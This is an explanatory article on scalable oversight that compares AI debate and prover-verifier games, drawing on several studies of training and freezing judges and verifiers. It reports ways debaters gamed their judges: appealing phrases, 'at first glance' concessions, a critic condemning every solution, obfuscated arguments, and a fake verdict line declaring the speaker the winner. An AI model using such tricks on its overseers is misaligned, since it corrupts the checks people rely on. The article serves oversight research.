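# Combining AI debate with trained verifiers

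## What are debate and prover–verifier games, and what could each lend the other?

Debate and prover–verifier games are two approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of training and checking AI models that are more capable than their supervisors. In AI safety via debate, two models argue over an answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. In a prover–verifier game, a capable but untrusted model called the prover submits a solution or an argument, and a weaker model called the verifier learns to tell correct submissions from incorrect ones. Both games draw on complexity theory, particularly the study of what a limited checker can learn from a powerful party it has no reason to trust. Debate usually trains only the models that argue, while a prover–verifier game also trains the checker but has no opponent to argue against the prover. Designs that combine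 the two aim for a checker that improves with training and also hears objections.

Suppose a company asks a strong model for a program that manages bookings for a meeting room. The program must accept a request exactly when it overlaps no existing booking. The model's program sorts bookings by starting time. For each request, it finds the last booking that starts no later than the request, and accepts if that booking ends by the time the request starts. It never checks the next booking. If the only existing booking is from 11:00 to 13:00 and a request comes in for 9:00 to 12:00, the program finds no earlier booking, so it accepts the request and double-books the room. The program handles most requests correctly, so an overseer weaker than the model, who reads the code once and runs a few ordinary tests, may well approve it.

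### The booking program in a debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The reward is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Here the question is whether the program meets its specification. Suppose Alice answers yes and Bob answers no. Alice argues that the list of bookings is sorted, so only a neighbouring booking can clash, and the program checks the neighbour. Bob replies that a request has two neighbours, and that the program accepts a request for 9:00 to 12:00 when 11:00 to 13:00 is already taken. Alice has no honest reply, and the judge can check Bob's example by following that one request through a few lines of code, without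 understanding the rest.

Training adjusts the debaters, which are normally two copies of one model. Each earns reward only for winning, not directly for being right. The judge's verdict replaces a ground-truth label (a known correct answer), so the method can in principle run on questions whose answers nobody knows. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, a deployed system can skip the arguing and stop at step 2, once the debaters have given their answers.

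Debate rewards the truth only if, as Irving and colleagues claim, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter for each setting. Someone might believe this of the booking program because it is correct only if it handles every possible list and request, so Bob needs to find only one failure. Irving and colleagues also make the point using complexity theory. If *H(q, x)* is a quick check that the judge can run on a question *q* and a supporting message *x*, then with one speaker the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H(q, x)* holds", the class NP. With an opponent, the form becomes "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H(q, x, y)* holds", so Alice's message *x* has to survive any reply *y* from Bob. Each further turn adds another alternation. With polynomially many turns, the class grows to PSPACE, which covers everything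 a computer can decide with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. These results assume perfect players, and Irving and colleagues offer them only as analogies.

Many experiments use a lopsided version of the game. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one player solve a mathematics problem and a second, the critic, argue that the solution was wrong. They sampled a weaker judge's verdict eight times. The solver's reward was the fraction *r* of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. Under these rules Alice would write the booking program instead of vouching for it, and training would favour programs that survive criticism.

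Theorists have also designed debates in which the judge rules on a single step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes one that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed for long computations that involve chance. At each step, debater A states a probability for the next bit of the computation's record, and debater B either lets the computation continue or stops it and objects. If B objects, the judge settles that one claim by consulting an oracle, a source of trusted answers that in practice would be a person. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the appeal is that a few human judgments are enough to catch a wrong claim.

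### The same program in a prover–verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with one speaker, the prover, and a trained listener, the verifier. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is correct. If the verifier assigns probability *p(y | x, z)* to answer *y* after reading input *x* and the prover's message *z*, its loss is −log *p(y | x, z)* for the correct *y*, and the prover's loss is −log *p*(yes | *x, z*). When the question is whether a program is correct, the two losses are equal if it is, but if the program has a bug, lowering the prover's loss raises the verifier's.

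In a prover–verifier game, the booking program is one of many in a training set, each labeled by whether it meets its specification. The prover reads the program and sends a single message, which might usefully name the lines that compare a request with the bookings before and after it. The verifier is too weak to search the whole program, so it checks those lines and outputs a probability that the program is correct. It can't ask a follow-up question, and only the prover sends messages. If the program is buggy, the prover can only point to something that resembles the missing comparison. When such a message fools the verifier, training uses the label to correct it. Every training program therefore needs a label, but the verifier doesn't need labels once it is in use.

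Anil and colleagues saw a small version of this. Their verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign, but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the blue plus when there was one. When there was none, it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier learned to reject it.

A verifier in the game should be both complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can always convince it when the right answer is yes, and sound if no prover can trick it into saying yes when the right answer is no. For the booking program, a complete verifier accepts a repaired version given a suitable explanation, and a sound one rejects the buggy version however well anyone argues for it. Soundness is much harder to achieve because it covers every possible prover, including ones that do not exist yet, and no neural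 network will achieve it perfectly. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to language models that solve school mathematics. Its targets were only a high acceptance rate on correct solutions and a low rate of false acceptance under attacks of limited strength.

The order of play matters a great deal, and in the version that works, the verifier leads. It commits to a rule for accepting programs before it knows which programs it will face, and the prover then looks for the message that does best against that rule. The verifier chooses its rule with this response in mind. A stable outcome of such a leader-follower game is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. The prover will find any flaw it can exploit, so the verifier's best choice is a rule without one. Anil and colleagues prove that, if a complete and sound rule exists,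 the verifier has found one if and only if the game has reached a verifier-leading equilibrium.

Other orders of play fail. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to anything informative in its messages, so the prover does best by sending nothing informative. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone". If both commit at once, the game can settle with a verifier that ignores all messages and a prover that has no reason to send good ones. A verifier that sees the particular program before it picks its rule doesn't need the prover. For the buggy booking program, it can pick "always answer no", which gives the right answer there but is useless for judging the next program.

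In practice nobody computes the equilibrium. Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in alternation, then tested the verifier by freezing it and training the prover further against it. On the plus-sign task, the verifier's precision, the share of its yes answers that were right, was 1.0 against the stronger prover and 0.99 when the experimenters optimised the messages directly. A verifier trained with a wholly cooperative prover had a precision of 0. The result is convincing for toy images, but on real programs the same test would show only that one attacker had failed with a given amount of optimisation.

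### Where each game falls short

The weak point of debate is the judge. In their experiment, Irving and colleagues used a small image classifier as the judge, which they trained to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels. They then held it fixed while an honest player and a lying player took turns revealing pixels to it. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate. They chose not to train the judge and players together because doing so "assumes knowledge of the truth at game time", and debate is meant to work without that knowledge.

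But a fixed judge keeps making the same mistakes, and a debater that trains against it for long enough can learn to exploit them. This is called reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task. Alice might discover that the judge sides with anyone who writes "formally verified" in bold, and then Bob's counterexample no longer affects the verdict. Critics can learn such tricks too. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports training runs in which the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The solver's accuracy still kept rising, so a fooled judge does not always ruin the training. However, Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the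 designers restrict the players.

Prover–verifier games retrain the verifier on the arguments that fooled it, which requires ground-truth labels. A developer who had labels for every question would have little need for a judge, so retraining is most useful if a judge trained on questions with known answers stays reliable on questions without them.

The verifier hears no opponent rebut the prover, so its position resembles that of the judge in consultancy, the usual baseline in debate experiments, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody replies. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested consultancy with human experts who had read a short story and judges who had not. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges reached the right answer in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates, and in about half of the consultancy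 errors the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the researchers found no difference between the two formats, which suggests that a second speaker helps only if it argues well enough to make use of its turn.

Kirchner and colleagues consider their set-up closer to consultancy than to debate because their verifier never sees both sides at once. If the verifier overlooks the second neighbour in the booking program, nobody will point it out. Training can teach a verifier to look for missing comparisons, but mostly for the kinds of mistake that appeared in its training programs, whereas a critic can point out a new kind when it comes up.

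An opponent doesn't help, however, if they can't find the flaw either. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran debates between people, many of them on physics questions, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that no participant can feasibly locate. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably picking the false one would amount to factoring the number. This tactic couldn't hide the booking bug, because a single failing request exposes it, but it might hide a flaw in a large encryption library defended by a ten-thousand-step proof. Bob could have good reason to think the library is broken and still be unable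 to name the bad step. A verifier that samples steps from the same proof would do no better.

There is also a theoretical limit on what the second player adds. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that if a debate's honest opponent is efficient, a single-prover protocol can replace the debate with the same guarantees, intuitively because the verifier could run that opponent itself. "Efficient" is meant in the theoretical sense, and in practice a small verifier cannot run a critic many times its size, so opponents can still be useful. But the result suggests that an opponent is worth having mainly when it brings computation or knowledge that the verifier lacks.

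To compare combinations with their parts, experimenters often report the performance gap recovered (PGR). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it for strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels. In general form it is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

In their case, the baseline was the weak supervisor's performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on ground truth. A PGR of 1 means the method closed the whole gap, and 0 means it did no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues' baseline was a solver trained against the judge with no critic, which peaked at 72.6% accuracy. Debate peaked at 74.7% and training on the answer key at 77.3%, so debate recovered 2.1 of 4.7 percentage points, or 45%. PGR is easy to misread because a small gain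 produces a large value when the ceiling is close to the baseline.

### Five ways to join them

The most direct way to combine the two methods is to add labels to debate. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a judge to predict correct answers from two debaters' arguments while the debaters trained to persuade it. They proposed later freezing such a judge and testing whether it stays reliable on a new task. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) instead gave a weak model debates as extra context while it learned from labels, then had it label examples for a strong model.

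Other designs change the players. A verifier can question several provers separately and compare their answers. Barnes and Christiano used a related device when they let a debater cross-examine a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate, which did not know what had been said since. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses obfuscated arguments by replacing one debater with an estimator. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, the estimator only assigns each a probability, and the prover picks the one to debate further, so the estimator never has to point to the bad step. Kirchner and colleagues' checkability training could also come before a debate, so that the booking program reaches the judge in a form a weak reader can follow.

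| Combination | What training changes | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Train the judge on debates | The judge and the debaters | A ground-truth label for each question that trains the judge |
| Train a verifier with transcripts | A weak verifier that reads debates, then a strong model that learns from the verifier's labels | Ground truth for the weak verifier only |
| Let a verifier question several provers | The verifier and the provers | Ground truth for the verifier's training problems |
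| Replace a debater with an estimator | The prover and the estimator | No answer key, but a trusted judgment on the small claims where the debate ends |
| Make solutions checkable before debate | The verifier and the prover in alternation, then the debaters | Ground truth for the checkability stage, none for the debate |

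## Does training the judge on debates make it more accurate?

Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic and New York University (NYU) proposed a version of debate in which the judge learns alongside the debaters. The judge trains on questions whose answers the experimenters know, and the debaters train by arguing against copies of themselves. Debaters learn what persuades the judge, while the judge learns which kinds of argument tend to accompany right answers. The proposal sets no rules for how to argue, because the researchers hope that good debating norms will emerge from this training. The judge reads the whole exchange and may decline to rule if neither side makes a convincing case, so a dishonest debater can't win just by confusing the judge. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman describes the judge as a person who gets feedback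 on their verdicts, but the first experiment used a language model instead.

### How the judge and the debaters trained together

Anthropic's researchers used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories that run to 5,000 to 8,000 words, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The dataset's makers wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming, so they gave five people 45 seconds each to search a story and counted a question as hard only if fewer than half of them got it right. The Anthropic researchers cut the options to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and let the debaters but not the judge read the story. Withholding the story weakens the judge, but this is only a stand-in for a judge that can read everything and still not understand it.

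Debaters could quote the story. A program checked each quotation against the text and marked it verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. This gave the judge some evidence it could rely on, but the check was strict and could hurt the honest side. One question asked whether Dan had taken his companion to a time machine factory or to a prison. The correct answer was the prison, and the story's clue is a pun, "This is where they do time". The debater arguing for the prison quoted that line, but the program marked the quotation unverified. The other debater supported the factory with several verified quotations.

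Each round of training went as follows:

1. The debater, a version of Claude 2, reads the story and one of 1,586 training questions. It writes an argument for answer A and, separately, one for answer B.
2. The judge, another version of Claude 2, reads the question, both answers and both arguments. It produces a raw score, called a logit, for each answer.
3. The difference between the two logits becomes the debater's reward.
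4. In some rounds the judge also trains, by ordinary supervised learning, to output the correct answer.

If the judge's logits are *ℓ*<sub>A</sub> and *ℓ*<sub>B</sub>, and *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the probabilities they imply, the rewards are

$$R_A = \ell_A - \ell_B = \log\frac{p_A}{p_B}, \qquad R_B = -R_A$$

A judge that puts 73% on answer A therefore gives the argument for A a reward of about +1 and the argument for B about −1. The researchers first added a score from a separate model of human preferences, then found that training worked about as well without it. The answer key is used only at step 4. A debater gets the same reward for winning with the wrong answer as with the right one, and only the judge is trained to favor the correct one. The judge thus has the same role as the verifier in a prover–verifier game, except that it always reads arguments for both answers.

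Each debate consists of two opening statements, with no rebuttals. In Anthropic's earlier attempts at longer debates, the models ignored their opponents and lost track of the argument, so the researchers settled for having the models try to anticipate objections in their opening statements.

### What the judge gained

Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 validation questions rose by 4.6 percentage points.

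| Training step | Judge that reads both arguments | Blind judge, which reads only the question and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge, a control, trained on the same questions and labels but without arguments. Wrong answers in reading tests can have a recognisable style, and a model might learn to spot it from 1,586 examples without getting any better at judging debates. If that had happened, the blind judge would have improved too. Instead, it memorised the training answers and got no better on new questions, so the judge trained on debates must have learned something about using arguments.

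The experiment can't show that having two opposing debaters helped, because it had no consultancy baseline. It also used only 500 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of nearly two percentage points. The error on the gain is probably smaller, because every version of the judge answered the same questions.

The judge's improvement seems to have come from its own training rather than from better debaters. Training raised the debaters' Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their results against one another, by about 100 points. A chess player who gained that much would go from winning half their games against an opponent to winning 64%. But when the researchers took one version of the judge and plotted its accuracy against the strength of evenly matched debaters, they saw no strong trend.

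When one debater was more skilled than the other, the judge was much less accurate, and its accuracy depended heavily on whether the stronger debater had the right answer. The judge from step 50 was notably less affected than earlier versions, though the researchers saw clear room for improvement. Debate depends on the truth giving its defender an advantage, but here a sufficiently skilled opponent could cancel much of that advantage. Self-play reduces the problem because two copies of one model are equally skilled, but one answer can still be easier to defend than the other.

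The most encouraging observation for judge training does not appear in any table. In early runs, when the judge was fixed, the debater learned to argue for a wrong answer by first conceding that the right one might look correct "at first glance", then claiming that a closer look supported its own side. The fixed judge favoured arguments that opened this way, whatever followed. The trick stopped being a problem once the judge was trained in parallel. A judge trained with an answer key can easily learn that a formula always accompanies the wrong answer, and it then counts the formula against the debater who uses it.

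### A judge trained before the debate begins

The NYU side of the collaboration instead trained its judge first and kept it fixed while the debaters learned, as described in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). The judge started as GPT-4-Turbo, whose stated probabilities were overconfident and therefore a poor reward signal. It was also too agreeable in consultancy, where it sided with the consultant 72% of the time although the consultant was right only half the time.

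To correct this, they fine-tuned the model on verdicts that people had given on earlier debates and consultancies, including those of Michael and colleagues, rather than on the correct answers. In preliminary work, the NYU group had found that training on correct answers produced a less well-calibrated judge, probably because the answers didn't include the confidence levels that people had given with their verdicts.

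That preliminary work, which used single-turn debates, most directly measures the effect of training the judge. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 69% to 74%. The Brier score, the average squared error of the judge's probabilities, fell from 0.29 to 0.17. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the judge did worse than that before fine-tuning. The group also tried two simple attacks. In one, the dishonest debater began and ended its speech by restating the question with its own answer. In the other, it ended its speech with a line in the judge's output format declaring itself the winner. Each attack raised the untrained judge's error rate by 10 points and had no measurable effect on the trained judge.

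For the main experiment, Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate QuALITY questions over two turns. They first trained it to imitate transcripts from human and GPT-4 debaters. Then they had it debate itself, sampled two speeches at each turn, and trained it towards the one that made the judge more confident in the speaker's side. They used the judge's probability as the reward. A version that used the logit, which is closer to Anthropic's choice, won 42% of its debates against the version rewarded with the probability.

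The model's win rate in debates against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the debaters that had only imitated transcripts. The judge had not changed, so this gain came entirely from better debating. In consultancy, training also made the model more persuasive. The judge accepted its position 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

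The debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words after training. The consultants appeared to quote less, and by the end of training 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to an untrained GPT-4o. Its judgments of which debaters were stronger correlated with the trained judge's at 0.98, but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Training seems to have taught the debaters to argue better in general and the consultants to appeal to one particular judge.

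Arnesen and colleagues then varied what the judge read to find out where debate's advantage over consultancy came from. The accuracies below are averages over all stages of the debaters' and consultants' training.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for one answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, read separately, with the judge's scores averaged | 72% |
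| The same two consultants, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate come from having a case for each answer and comparing them directly. Rebuttal seems to have contributed little to the other two, because the judge was just as accurate on single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply. Arnesen and colleagues think those two points may come from training against an opponent, which makes unsupported claims a losing strategy. Anthropic's debaters also never replied to each other, so its judge may mostly have learned to compare two sets of evidence.

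### Little has followed

Both studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026, Claude 2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the debaters' failure to rebut each other may be due more to weak models than to debate itself. But few projects have tried training the judge during the debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) lists three projects that trained debaters: the NYU experiment, the runs in which a critic learned to condemn every solution, and the DeepMind work of Kenton and colleagues. All three held the judge fixed while the debaters trained. In the second project, the researchers note that developers could fine-tune a judge on human verdicts beforehand or keep improving it during training, but their experiments did neither.

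Results with newer judges suggest that untrained judges have room to improve. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about science and technology before several judges that had no training in the task. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. One explanation they mention is that models fine-tuned to answer questions directly have little practice at judging debates. If so, training them to judge debates is the obvious remedy. Another is that the judges probably knew most of the answers already and had little to gain from the arguments, a problem that such training would not fix.

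### The problem of labels

Training a judge on an answer key requires the labels that debate was meant to avoid. A developer who has a key would find it simpler to reward the model directly for right answers, and this method beat debate in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

Judges are needed for tasks that have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues call these tasks fuzzy, and their examples include good writing, open-ended research and qualities of code that tests don't capture, such as maintainability. They chose mathematics only because its known answers let them measure how well debate worked, and they kept those answers out of the debate training.

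People can judge a debate without an answer key, so one option is to train the model on human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did. The model can learn to rule as people would, but it also learns their mistakes. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised human judges' accuracy only from 41.3% to 57.6%, so a model that copied them perfectly would be wrong more than 40% of the time. Those judges were non-experts, many of whom started with a false belief about the topic, and they read fairly short debates. Better judges would provide better labels, but human verdicts are most reliable on questions that people can already settle with some help, and debate is meant to work on harder questions than those.

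The Anthropic researchers proposed a different reply, which is to train the judge where answers exist and use it where they don't. The test they suggested runs like this:

1. Collect a varied set of tasks with reliable answers.
2. Train a judge and debaters together on those tasks, and confirm that the judge improves on held-out questions from the same tasks.
3. Pick a new task and freeze the judge.
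4. Train debaters on the new task by self-play, preferably as a separate model from the original debaters.
5. Check whether the frozen judge becomes reliable as the debaters' arguments improve.

The new task also needs an answer key, but only in step 5, to measure the outcome and not to train the judge. In the previous section's booking program example, the judge might train on debates about reading questions and mathematics, then rule on debates about code. The experimenters would know the bugs in that code but would not use them in training. If the judge did well, a developer would have some reason to trust it on code that nobody has checked.

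The plan assumes that judging arguments is a general skill. A judge that has learned to notice unanswered objections, or evidence that doesn't support the conclusion, could use that on any subject, whereas learning which quotations tend to settle questions about science fiction stories wouldn't help with other subjects. Comparison with the blind-judge baseline can't show which kind of learning happened, because both kinds help only when the judge has arguments to read.

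### What is known about transfer

No one seems to have tested yet whether a judge's training on debates transfers between domains. Bowman listed this as a next step in 2023, and none of the three debate-training projects in the overview by Carro and colleagues attempted it with a trained judge. The existing evidence covers smaller changes. Anthropic's judge improved on new questions from the same dataset. The NYU judge was trained on debates by people and GPT-4 and could still judge a Llama debater that was absent from its training data, again on QuALITY. The change of speaker did have some effect. At first the judge accepted the new consultant's position only 36% of the time, which Arnesen and colleagues attribute to either the consultant model's weakness or its unfamiliar style.

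The closest systematic evidence comes from outside debate. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct solution from two written by the same model. They used three base models and three training methods, and took the solutions from either older, weaker models or newer, stronger ones. On competition mathematics, all nine judges trained on weak models' solutions did worse on strong models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

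Part of that drop could be because strong models make subtler mistakes. So Singh and colleagues also trained judges on the strong models' solutions, and these judges did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on such solutions. At least that much of the loss was therefore avoidable. For two of the three base models, updating an old judge with new examples worked about as well as training a new one from scratch. But every update needs fresh labels, which a developer with a frozen judge and a new task doesn't have.

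Singh and colleagues found that judges were also usually less accurate on new questions. In 17 of 18 comparisons, a judge did worse on questions it had never seen than on fresh solutions to questions from its training set, by as much as 10.2 percentage points. Both sets of questions came from the same collection of mathematics problems, whereas the Anthropic plan requires the judge to transfer to a different task.

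Debate might make the jump to new questions easier, since the arguments give the judge information about the new question, while Singh and colleagues' judges had only the solutions. But debate also adds a difficulty. Nobody had trained Singh and colleagues' solution-writing models to fool the judge, whereas the debaters in step 4 of the plan train only to do that. The "at first glance" trick disappeared because the judge kept learning, and freezing the judge removes that defence. Kenton and colleagues suspect that even a very intelligent fixed judge needs some other protection, and they see the opposing debater as one. Once the judge is frozen, the plan therefore relies on the debaters to expose each other's tricks.

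In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) give a discouraging theoretical answer to the question of how accurate a frozen judge would have to be. In their model, a learner faces a stream of questions. For each one, the learner proposes an answer, the debaters argue, and the judge gives a verdict. The learner never sees the true answer, and it knows only that the judge's standard belongs to a given set. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues count how often the learner proposes a wrong answer.

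In ordinary learning from labels, *k* corrupted labels cause about *k* extra mistakes, plus terms that matter less as *k* grows. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the learner's error rate can approach 1%. Learning from verdicts can be much more sensitive to errors. For any constant *d* greater than 1, Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes when the judge is perfect, but every learner makes at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes when *k* verdicts are corrupted. With *d* = 10 and 1% of verdicts wrong, the learner could be wrong 10% of the time, up to a constant factor, and more training need not lower that rate.

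These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and practical tasks may be easier, as the runs with the harsh critic suggest. Still, the best judge in Anthropic's experiment was wrong on 22% of questions from the same dataset it had trained on. If errors multiply even slightly on a new task, a gain of four or five points in judge accuracy is far from enough.

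## Can debates supply training data for a verifier?

Debates can also help train a model to check answers. A weak model reads the debaters' arguments while it trains on questions with known answers, then labels new questions for a strong model. The debaters themselves are not trained in this design.

Lang and colleagues built this pipeline on the weak-to-strong training of Burns and colleagues, in which a strong model trained by a weaker one often ends up more accurate than its teacher. Lang and colleagues added debates to improve the teacher.

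### From transcript to label

The pipeline has six steps:

1. Turn each dataset into yes-or-no items, each with a question, a proposed answer and a label for whether the answer is correct. Take up to 20,000 items and split them in half.
2. Have two copies of the strong model, Qwen-14B, debate each item over three turns. One argues that the answer is correct, the other argues that it is incorrect and lists flaws in the first argument, and the first replies.
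3. Attach the transcripts to the items in the first half, and fine-tune a weak model, Qwen-7B, to predict the correct labels.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are four weak models. In the main version, each reads a different debate about the same item.
5. Have the four weak models label the second half, and average their predictions.
6. Fine-tune Qwen-14B on the averaged labels.

The debates are fairly crude. One asks what people use to lift scrap iron, and the proposed answer is electromagnets. The first debater explains that a current through a coil produces a magnetic field that attracts the metal. The second objects that the field is too weak for lifting and that electromagnets only "hold and manipulate" metal. Lang and colleagues consider the reply to this objection convincing, but it merely insists that electromagnets do lift metal. A weak model that didn't already know the answer would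 have little to go on except which side sounded more sensible.

They tested the pipeline on science exam questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), commonsense questions about short narratives (CosmosQA) and human preferences between chatbot replies (AnthropicHH). The table gives accuracy in percent. The middle four columns give the strong model's accuracy after it has learned from weak labels, and differ only in where the labels came from.

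| Dataset | Weak model, no debates | Labels from one weak model, no debates | Labels from one weak model that read debates | Labels from four that read the same debates | Labels from four that read different debates | Strong model trained on the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
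| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

The full method recovers much more of the performance gap than ordinary weak-to-strong training does: 76% rather than 44% on SciQ, 69% rather than 51% on BoolQ, 57% rather than 30% on CosmosQA and 70% rather than 35% on AnthropicHH. It also beats two baselines from Burns and colleagues that give some weight to the strong model's own predictions when they disagree with the labels.

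But the gaps between the weak model and the ceiling are small. On SciQ the gap is only 3.4 percentage points, so an extra 1.1 points of accuracy adds 32 points of PGR. The AnthropicHH result is close to meaningless because even the model trained on the answer key got only 50.8%. Lang and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect items, so guessing would score about 50%.

### Is it the debates or the ensemble?

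A single weak model that reads debates improves the strong model by 0.2 points on three datasets and not at all on the fourth. Training four weak models on the same debates adds at most another 0.2 points. Giving each weak model its own debates adds the most, 0.4 to 0.8 points, which is more than half of the total gain on every dataset.

There are two possible explanations for this. Four debates may bring up more relevant facts than one, giving the four weak models more information between them. Or the debates may help mainly by adding variety, because each transcript leads its reader to different mistakes and averaging cancels some of them out. The researchers didn't include an ensemble that varied in some other way and read no debates, which they would have needed to separate the two explanations.

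Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, trained seven copies of a small GPT-2 model on random resamples of SciQ, without any debates, and combined their predictions. The combined teacher was 71.4% accurate, up from 69.4% for a single model, and a larger GPT-2 that learned from its labels improved from 71.7% to 72.7%. Lang and colleagues gained about as much on the same dataset from debates and an ensemble together. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-2 is far weaker than Qwen and had more room to improve, but they show that variety alone can produce a gain of this size.

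Lang and colleagues also replaced the debates with consultancy for a randomly chosen answer. The strong model scored between 49.3% and 91.5% across datasets, 0.5 to 1.1 points below the full method. It's unclear whether the consultancy version had an ensemble. If it didn't, the right comparison is with the single weak model that read debates, and debate's advantage shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.4 points.

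Longer debates didn't help either. Accuracy on SciQ and AnthropicHH fell once debates went past three turns, apparently because the debaters could no longer follow the transcripts. More recent models handle a third turn better. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by forbidding it to reason step by step, its verdicts stayed more reliable with three-turn debates than with two-turn debates.

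### The teacher has to be able to read a debate

Sang and colleagues also tried debate. Their scheme was much like the later one, except that the teacher had no training for the task. Two copies of Qwen-7B explained why a proposed answer was right or wrong, then revised their explanations twice after seeing each other's. The teacher, a chat model with 1.8 billion parameters, read both explanations and answered yes or no. Sang and colleagues then trained a third Qwen-7B on those verdicts.

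Debate lowered the teacher's accuracy, which was 67.6% without help, 64.2% after it read the first explanations and 66.7% after the final revisions. The student's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 82.2%. In one failure, the proposed answer was that organic chemistry is the chemistry of hydrogen. The teacher rejected this when it saw only the question and answer, but accepted it after one debater pointed out that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living things, even though the other debater had correctly said that the field is about compounds containing carbon.

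Sang and colleagues attribute the result to the length and tangled logic of the debates, which were too much for such a small model. They also suggest that debate may not suit questions with definite factual answers. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) gives some support to the second explanation, since it reports mixed results for debate on tasks where the judge has the same information as the debaters.

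Plain background knowledge did help the teacher. When Qwen-7B wrote a few relevant facts without taking a side, the teacher's accuracy rose to 74.9% and the student's to 84.8%. This is clearly the better method when the helper is cooperative. But it can't replace debate, because it relies on the strong model to choose its facts honestly, and an untrusted model could choose them to mislead.

### Training one model to weigh conflicting answers

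If weak models read debates badly, one remedy is to train them directly on disagreements. Two methods from 2026 do this for mathematics. Both aim to make reasoning more accurate and use cooperative debate, in which copies of a model compare and revise their answers. Neither is a method for overseeing an untrusted model, since no copy has a reason to defend a wrong answer.

The first is Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a single model both to solve problems and to choose between solutions. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the method keeps only problems with both right and wrong solutions. It then picks two of the eight, either at random or by taking one with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model reads both and writes a final answer. Every response, first or second,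 earns +1 if its answer is correct and −1 if it isn't.

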